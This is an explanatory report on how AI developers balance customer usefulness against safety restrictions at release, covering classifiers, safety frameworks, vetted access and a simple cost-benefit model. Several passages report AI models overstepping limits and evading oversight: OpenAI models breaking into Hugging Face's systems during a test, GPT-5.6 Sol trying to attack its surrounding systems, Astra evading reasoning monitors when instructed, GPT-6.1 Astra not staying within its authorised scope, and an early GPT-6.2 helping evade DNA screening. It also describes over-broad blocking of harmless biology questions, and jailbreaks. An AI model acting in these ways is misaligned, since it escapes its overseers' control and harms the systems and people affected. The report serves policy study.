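# How AI developers trade usefulness to customers against safety restrictions when they release a model

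## What is being decided when a model is released

A large language model is a program that learns from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, train the most capable models and sell access to them. Training produces a set of numbers, called the model's weights, which the company normally keeps to itself. The customer sends a request over the internet, and the company runs the model on its own machines and sends back an answer. Because the company controls everything between the request and the answer, it can sell a product that does less than the model can do.

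A *restriction* is anything that makes the public version of a model do less than the underlying model can. The *public version* is the one any customer can use without vetting, whether free, by subscription or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. A restriction can apply to only a few subjects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example. The payments company Stripe tried it before the launch and, according to Anthropic, reported that it took one day to complete a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. But a customer who asks the same product to turn a web browser flaw into a working attack gets, at most, help from an older and weaker model.

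### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The history of Fable 5 began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plan to make generally available. The model had turned out to be very good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

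Anthropic explained its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The company attributed the decision largely to the model's skill at attack and defence. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, had not required the decision. Although the public could not use the model, Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

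One precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonations and spam. It then released larger versions one at a time, so that people could assess each before the next. This "staged release" ended in November with the largest version, when OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

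Since then, both the evidence behind such decisions and the means of carrying them out have changed. With GPT-2, OpenAI was guarding against harms it could foresee but had not observed. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts that general precaution with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back a model that had already produced exploits for widely used software. Each stage of GPT-2's release was a separate model of a different size, and OpenAI published the weights, which it could not afterwards recall. A company that keeps the weights and sells only access can offer one model to different people under different restrictions, and can change those restrictions later.

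Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, when it released one new model under two names. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the company describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" with the same weights. Fable 5 is the public one. It comes with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that read requests or answers and flag those that may be dangerous. When they flag something, Fable 5 usually makes use of a *fallback*: the request goes to an older, weaker model, at the launch Claude Opus 4.8, instead of meeting a refusal. Mythos 5 is for approved users and lacks some of these restrictions. Anthropic published these terms for the two, which appear here beside the earlier ones for Mythos Preview:

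| | Mythos Preview (April) | Fable 5 (June) | Mythos 5 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Selected organisations | Any paying customer | Organisations with access to Mythos Preview, with some biology researchers to follow |
| Requests for help with hacking | Answers, for defensive work | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Answers, for approved security users |
| Price per million tokens read / written | $25 / $125 | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |

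When Fable 5's classifiers send a request to Opus 4.8 instead, how much ability the customer loses depends on the task. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to write a working exploit against the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so the customer loses nearly all of the ability. In another test, the model has to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description. Mythos 5 managed 83.8% and Opus 4.8 78.1%, so the customer loses little. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on subjects that don't trigger the classifiers.

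Anthropic kept the arrangement when it later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills, giving unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

### Three choices

Releasing a model involves three choices: how capable to make the underlying model, what the public version will do, and who may use a fuller version. A company can change one without changing the others, although people who discuss a release often treat them as a single choice.

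Training mostly determines how capable a model is, and the developer has limited control over which abilities the model gains from it. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in programming and reasoning, so a company that trains a model to program better should expect it to hack better too. Similarly, in biology, Anthropic's new models did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task.

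Developers check for abilities of this kind against *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2, though it calls the second judgement much less clear than it was for earlier models. These findings are about the underlying model, so they also apply to the model inside Fable 5, which has the same weights, regardless of what the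 public can get Fable 5 to do.

A company can decide late what the public version of a model will do, and can revise that decision after the release without retraining anything. This decision is what changed between April and June. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos 5 performed much like Mythos Preview on its hacking tests. So the model that Anthropic put on general sale in June was, with its restrictions off, about as dangerous in hacking as the one it had withheld in April. Anthropic says that by June it had safeguards it trusted. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, to that effect.

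The remaining decision is who may use a version with fewer restrictions. A *vetted access* programme gives approved organisations such a version, with restrictions removed only in particular subjects. Security organisations with Mythos 5 get a model without the restrictions on hacking, while the programme that Anthropic planned for biologists in June would remove the restrictions on biology and chemistry but keep those on hacking. A company can also offer vetted access without releasing a public version, as happened with Mythos Preview.

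### The customers

The public version has to serve several kinds of customer. Individual subscribers pay a regular fee and use the model through a website or an app. Businesses buy subscriptions for their staff or pay according to how much their staff use the model. Developers build the model into their own software through the API and pay by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. At Fable 5's launch prices, a job in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs a developer $20. The same job would have cost $50 on Mythos Preview and about $10 on Opus 4.8.

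Subscribers do not see these sums. Tech Brew reported that the developer Simon Willison used $110 worth of tokens in a day of testing Fable 5, which his subscription covered. Anthropic initially included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June and planned to charge subscribers for usage after that, because it could not predict demand and had limited computing capacity. Terms like these determine how much of the model customers can afford to use, separately from any restrictions on what it will do for them once they have paid.

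A restriction also works differently for app users and API developers. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 automatically and the user sees a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, and developers who want the fallback to Opus 4.8 have to switch it on or write it into their software.

### Why cybersecurity and biology are the hard cases

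Many customer requests raise no question of misuse. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This is an early figure from the company's own data, and as an average it is a poor guide to how often a security engineer or a virologist encounters a fallback. Their fields are difficult because so much of the work is *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge or help can serve both legitimate work and attacks.

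Suppose an engineer at a hospital wants to know whether a flaw in the hospital's records system is serious. She asks the model to find the flaw and write an exploit for it, since a working exploit proves that the flaw needs fixing before the others on her list. A criminal who wants to break into the hospital needs the same flaw and the same exploit, and can ask for them in the same words. Their actions differ only afterwards, when the engineer repairs the system and the criminal attacks it. A company cannot be sure from the request alone which of them sent it, and it cannot rely on what they write about themselves, because the criminal can claim to work for the hospital.

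The viral shells in Anthropic's test show the same difficulty in biology. They come from adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into the body. A model that can predict which altered shells will hold together saves those researchers work, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic classes virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, and much of drug development depends on them.

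How much danger an answer adds depends on how much more it helps a malicious person than other sources would. This extra help is called *uplift*. An alarming fact provides no uplift if any search engine can find it. To estimate uplift, testers compare people with and without the model. In one trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates worked on a chemical weapons scenario with the model's help, three others had only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic reported that the uplift was mostly moderate and that the model could not overcome the physical problems of producing a weapon at scale. Because the comparison group had only three people, the trial can give only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

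A classifier that sorts dual-use requests will sometimes let a dangerous request through and sometimes flag a harmless one as dangerous, which is called a *false positive*. Setting it to flag more readily lets fewer dangerous requests through but produces more false positives. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to flag readily, and at launch it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, regardless of who was asking.

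Some users will also try to get around the classifiers with a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to answer as if it had no restrictions, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. The weights behind Fable 5 still have the full abilities of Mythos 5, so a successful jailbreak can give users access to them. A jailbreak could not do this if Anthropic had sold a weaker model instead.

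Fable 5's classifiers also screen for misuse through *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. A single answer may be harmless, but someone who collects enough of them could use them to build a model with some of Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic says that it has found large-scale attempts to distill its earlier models, and that it worries the copies could be sold without safeguards.

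## How a developer decides whether to release a model, and in what form

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide whether and how to release a model under a written policy, usually called a frontier safety framework. Each company names the abilities it considers most dangerous and describes the safeguards it will use once a model has them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies and that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. The companies still write and amend the policies themselves.

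### From a capability test to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI systems. In each area, OpenAI aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

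OpenAI tests a variant of the model that almost never refuses, rather than the public version, and gives it the best tools available to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can add what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or trials with human experts. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

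The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says this decision rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes the test scores and how reliable the tests were.

If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose a safeguard for each, and decide how to measure whether it works and how well it must work. OpenAI may argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help at all, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more tests, or proposes stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. Such proposals can lead to a restricted public version or a vetted access programme.

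OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model it rates High. If it rates a model Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI also committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards such a model needs.

In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this phrase would fit any level of danger, so a reader learns very little from it about the High standard. The objection is fair as far as the wording goes. OpenAI lists examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but says the list is illustrative and not binding for any particular launch.

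Anthropic has moved further from fixed requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) no longer lists the controls that each future level of ability would require. The company found such lists too rigid, and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. It sets out its own arguments in a Risk Report covering all its public models, issued every three to six months on a schedule separate from its launches. But when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model, which can be part of the system card.

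The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2), for sabotage by AI systems whose goals differ from those their developer intended, and for the automation of research. Once a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include classifiers, exemptions only for trusted users, a continuing search for jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. The policy has no threshold for hacking, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

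Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, likewise starts from Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model would need additional safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, said that it applies safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels, and that its assessment of a model includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

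### Who signs off

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

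Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks to inform release decisions. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, must both approve the Risk Report as adequate and approve any deployment that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

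At least 200 Anthropic employees see the report without redactions. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The trust can also request a review at other times.

Google added a governance section to its safety framework in version 3.1. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but finds that section thin, and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

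### Clauses about competitors

Holding back a model may achieve little if a rival releases a similar one without safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both have provisions for this situation.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on what the other developer does. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with weak ones.

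Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and replaced that promise. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

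Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a release are conditional. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release to do so. Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April that the company can also pause in other circumstances.

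### Astra: a Critical rating and a restricted release

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time. It had already treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February. In early August, tests of a new model, Astra, gave much stronger results. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level.

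A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and write working exploits for them with no human help. It has to manage this for flaws of every severity, and in many well-defended critical systems.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal".

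OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model develops exploits for known vulnerabilities. Some of those vulnerabilities might have been in its training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 serious ones that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while producing much less text. During the test, it also discovered and used two zero-days.

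Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one series of exploits that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

This is strong evidence of the ability in the first condition. OpenAI also described the rating in much the same terms as that condition, and published less about the second. But its examples come from browsers and an operating system, while the condition covers "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would apply to software it gave no results for. Given that doubt, it chose the stricter rating, which required it to add safeguards.

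OpenAI had more room for interpretation in what it did next. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August it paused only the internal uses of Astra that didn't meet new security requirements.

In July, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, cites both this incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. By then, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was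 still on hold at that date and resumed on 28 August. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring of models in training, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra against the 2025 thresholds and, in the same announcement, explained what safeguards a model with such abilities required. On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have set that standard before developing the model any further, but it worked out the standard while development continued.

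The tests of Astra's safeguards gave good results, with one exception. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring are meant to handle the requests that the model fails to refuse. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also built a test in which a model could try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the extremely difficult tasks it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none.

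As one safeguard, OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs that they are about to do something unauthorised. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this had become harder with GPT-6 Astra, which was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI still released the model, relying on its better results in the other tests. Six days later, the company amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

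The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking help for a small group of testers, planned to give defenders wider access later, and warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI decided differently about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company was shelving the model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models such as this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

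The reported fault helps to explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 instead of releasing it with restrictions, as it had done with Astra. A company worried that criminals will ask for exploits can block those requests and leave the rest of the model on sale. But a model that oversteps its instructions may do so on a harmless task for an honest customer, so blocking certain subjects or vetting customers helps little. OpenAI can monitor the model and stop it, as it does with Astra, but it has said that it doesn't want monitoring to replace good behaviour by the model. Astra had done well on this point, as OpenAI had reported that it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope.

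By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before it could go to customers. A fault like the one found in GPT-6.1 can therefore delay a model before OpenAI decides whether to release it publicly.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave it only to selected users, a middle course between putting it on general sale and holding it back entirely. Anthropic handled Mythos Preview similarly in April.

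### What outside testers can change

Developers often let outside organisations test a model before launch. OpenAI's framework provides for this when the company thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". The findings then go to the Safety Advisory Group along with other evidence.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such test in detail. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, on 26 October and sent preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

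The testers had several versions of the same model, so they could examine each layer of protection separately. One version had all the safeguards planned for the public release. Another lacked the biological classifiers, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. A third had no biological safeguards.

Companies that make DNA to order check the orders for dangerous sequences. The important finding came from a test of whether, and how well, the model would help someone evade these checks. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping to evade the screening. SecureBio pointed out that the same help could work with a dangerous sequence.

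After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a version that refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers off. The versions with full safeguards had always refused all of them, so an ordinary customer who asked directly would have been refused even before the change. The change matters when a jailbreak has defeated the classifiers or OpenAI has switched them off for a trusted organisation.

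SecureBio found no comparable change in what the model could do. GPT-6.2 scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the human experts' score of 21.6%. Without any safeguards, it scored 69.8% at evading DNA screening, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. These scores alone would have given OpenAI little reason to alter the model. The testers had no say in whether the launch went ahead, but they got the problem fixed because they could examine a layer of protection that the public version's classifiers would have hidden, and because they reported the problem 18 days before launch.

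### Where the policies leave room for judgement

Tests of dangerous abilities become less conclusive as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that its safety case would not depend on that one judgement.

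The companies can also change the thresholds. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, and two weeks later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after judging that neither model reached it. In July it revised the threshold for automated AI research, clarifying that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, including political manipulation, from its framework and left it to other company policies.

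Such changes can be sensible. The companies wrote the early thresholds before any model came near them, and some turned out to be hard to apply. Anthropic said it changed the weapons threshold to match more closely the danger it had in mind. It publishes each version of the policy with a list of changes, so anyone can compare the wording. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a particular model would have crossed the old threshold, because only the company has the full test results.

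The policies give the least guidance on benefits to customers. Anthropic's policy gives the most, since it requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. But it doesn't specify whose benefits count, how to measure them or how large they must be. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is to "strive" for recommendations that reduce the risk with as little disruption as possible, which makes usefulness a consideration but doesn't establish how much it counts. Google DeepMind's phrase about "risk acceptability" mentions only the risk.

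Suppose a developer can set a classifier in two ways. One setting stops 99% of dangerous requests and interrupts one harmless request in a thousand. The other stops 99.9% and interrupts one in fifty. Under OpenAI's framework, staff have to decide whether stopping 99% is enough to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. If they decide that it is, the framework has no rule for judging whether the extra protection is worth twenty times as many interruptions. It also has no limit on how many interruptions customers should bear before the company gives up on a public release, which staff would need if they decided 99% was too low.

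OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. However, it tested the model without the surrounding safeguards, so the result leaves out the harmless requests that a classifier would have blocked.

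## The argument that restrictions let customers benefit sooner

The safety frameworks give little guidance on how much weight to give benefits to customers, but Anthropic has explained how it weighed them for Fable 5. When it launched the model on 9 June 2026, the company said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to "release the model both safely and quickly". On biology and chemistry, it said its priority had been a safe release as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

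Customers got the same explanation inside the product. In July, users complained that Fable 5 was flagging school-level biology, including a question about how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. One of them received a notice that called the safeguards "intentionally broad right now". According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), the notice added that the broad safeguards let Anthropic offer Mythos-level abilities sooner.

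In its fullest account, on 7 August, Anthropic said it had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests so that it could offer the model to people in other fields while it worked on a more precise classifier. It said holding the model back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access "by weeks or months".

OpenAI's statement about Astra is similar to Anthropic's in most respects. OpenAI expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and promised to keep adjusting them. But it said the friction was meant to protect against misuse, and did not present it as a trade-off for an earlier release. It emphasised that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the protections. The two companies' explanations differ more than their actions. Anthropic had also kept a model of this kind from the public for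 nine weeks, and OpenAI also released Astra before its safeguards were as precise as it wanted.

Google made a different trade with Gemini 4 Argon, which it first released only to selected users. Everyone else had to wait, including people whose requests no classifier would ever flag. Anthropic argues that such people shouldn't have to wait.

### The premises and a simple model

The argument depends on six claims:

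- Precise safeguards take time to build.
- Broad safeguards are ready now.
- Most customers rarely run into them.
- Customers gain more from having the model early than they lose through the restrictions.
- The remaining risk is acceptable.
- The restrictions will narrow as the safeguards improve.

A simple mathematical model helps show how the claims about benefit and risk fit together. Let *V* be the daily value that the unrestricted new model would add over its predecessor, summed across everyone who would use it. Let *f* be the share of *V* that the restrictions remove. The expected daily harm, which weights each possible harm by its probability, is *h* with the restrictions and *H* without them.

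While the developer works on better safeguards, it can wait, release a restricted version or release an unrestricted one. Waiting counts as zero because customers keep the old model. A restricted release yields a net benefit of (1 − *f*)*V* − *h* per day, and an unrestricted release yields *V* − *H*. A restricted release is therefore better than waiting if its usefulness, (1 − *f*)*V*, is greater than its harm, *h*. It is better than an unrestricted release if the harm the restrictions prevent, *H* − *h*, is greater than the usefulness they remove, *fV*.

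Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose *V* is $10 million a day, the restrictions take away a tenth of it, and the expected harm is $1 million a day with restrictions and $5 million without:

| Option | Benefit per day | Expected harm per day | Net per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Restricted release | $9 million | $1 million | $8 million |
| Unrestricted release | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

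If better safeguards are 60 days away, waiting for them means forgoing the $480 million that a restricted release would yield in that time. Releasing without restrictions would yield $300 million over the same period, so the restricted release yields much more than either alternative.

Fable 5's fallback makes *f* easier to interpret, because a customer whose request goes to the older model loses exactly what the new model would have added on that request. A customer whose request is refused can lose more, since they get no answer until they take the request elsewhere. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on a personal website, accepts Anthropic's view that a fallback with a notice is much better than a flat refusal.

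### A customer whose work is mostly blocked

The example treats all customers as one group, but a biology laboratory that designs drugs might benefit little from the restricted release. If the unrestricted model would be worth $20,000 a day to the laboratory and the restrictions removed 95% of that value (these numbers are also invented), the restricted release would be worth $1,000 a day, which is hardly different from waiting.

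If every customer were like this laboratory, and the other numbers stayed the same, a restricted release would bring in $0.5 million a day against $1 million of expected harm, which is worse than waiting and far worse than an unrestricted release. The harm figures would probably change, though. Blocking nearly all of the work would lower *h*, and *H* could be much higher than $5 million if every customer wanted help with dangerous biology. At an *H* of $50 million, the unrestricted release would be by far the worst option. But whatever the harm figures are, a restricted release would give almost no benefit to a customer with *f* near 1, so the case for it depends on the benefit to other customers.

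Such a laboratory may also have more to lose than most. Anthropic reported at the launch that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of the 14 protein targets in the study yielded strong candidates. These are the company's figures for its own product, and most drug candidates fail later. Still, some of the new model's most valuable uses appear to be in work that the public version blocks. Anthropic tells customers in a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, that it doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

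Anthropic can fairly reply to the laboratory that delaying the release would not have helped it either. Two months after the launch, the company had narrowed its biology classifier considerably but was still blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until the model could serve professional biologists safely, neither they nor any other customers could have used it in the meantime.

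This reply assumes that releasing the model to others does not slow down the work on the laboratory's access. It could, because a company already earning money from its other customers is under less pressure to finish that work. The early release could also speed the work up, if it brings in information or money that the company uses for it.

### Sessions affected and value lost

To support the claim that most customers rarely encounter the restrictions, Anthropic cites its launch figure that they affect fewer than 5% of sessions. A share of sessions can differ greatly from a share of value, so *f* is not necessarily 0.05.

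The share of sessions that the classifiers flag does not determine *f*. Suppose they flag five sessions out of 100. In each of the other 95, someone drafts a letter or fixes a small program, and the new model is worth $1 more to them than the old one. If the five flagged sessions come from security engineers and chemists to whom the new model would have been worth $40 more each time, the restrictions remove $200 out of a possible $295, so *f* is about 0.68. If the five are instead questions about caterpillars, which the old model answers nearly as well, the loss might be ten cents each and *f* would be about 0.005.

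Fable 5's actual losses probably include both kinds. With the fallback, a customer loses almost nothing when the task is to reproduce a known vulnerability and nearly everything when it is to write a Firefox exploit. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives an example of concentrated losses in science, where Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level questions falls from 93% to 56% if refusals count as failures.

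The effect of a fallback also depends on how much of the session remains. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. A fallback near the start of a long programming job may deprive the customer of most of what they were paying for, while one on the last question of the day has very little effect. Each counts as one affected session in Anthropic's figure.

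The figure also leaves out sessions that never took place. A drug company that reads the help page and doesn't buy Fable 5 adds no flagged sessions, although it gets none of the model's benefits. Customers who leave stop adding flagged sessions too. After Fable 5 flagged a question about open problems in cancer research, the physician Derya Unutmaz wrote that he wouldn't waste any more time on it, and NDTV Profit reported that some users were threatening to cancel their subscriptions. As people in the restricted fields stop using the model, the share of affected sessions falls, even though the restrictions have not improved.

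Anthropic could answer that a low average is enough to support the argument. If the great majority of sessions get the full model, customers gain a large benefit whatever the minority loses, and they would have gone without it had the company waited. That answer is sound when the alternative is waiting, but to compare its restrictions with a different set, the company needs an estimate of *f* itself, which the session figure doesn't provide.

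### How long precise safeguards take

Anthropic says it spent several weeks making its classifier more precise for its August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The classifier learns from written rules about what to allow and block, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Staff rewrote the rules to describe in detail the harmless uses to allow, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research.

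A broad classifier is quicker to build because it mostly has to recognise that a request is about biology. A precise one has to tell a question about laboratory results from a request for help with a step in growing a pathogen, even when the person asking has disguised that request as a question about results.

Blocking more requests also provides some protection against the classifier's own mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the company deliberately blocks. Most jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so if the margin is wide, a user who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches something in the margin rather than the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's, and said it did this to make the model's other abilities widely available.

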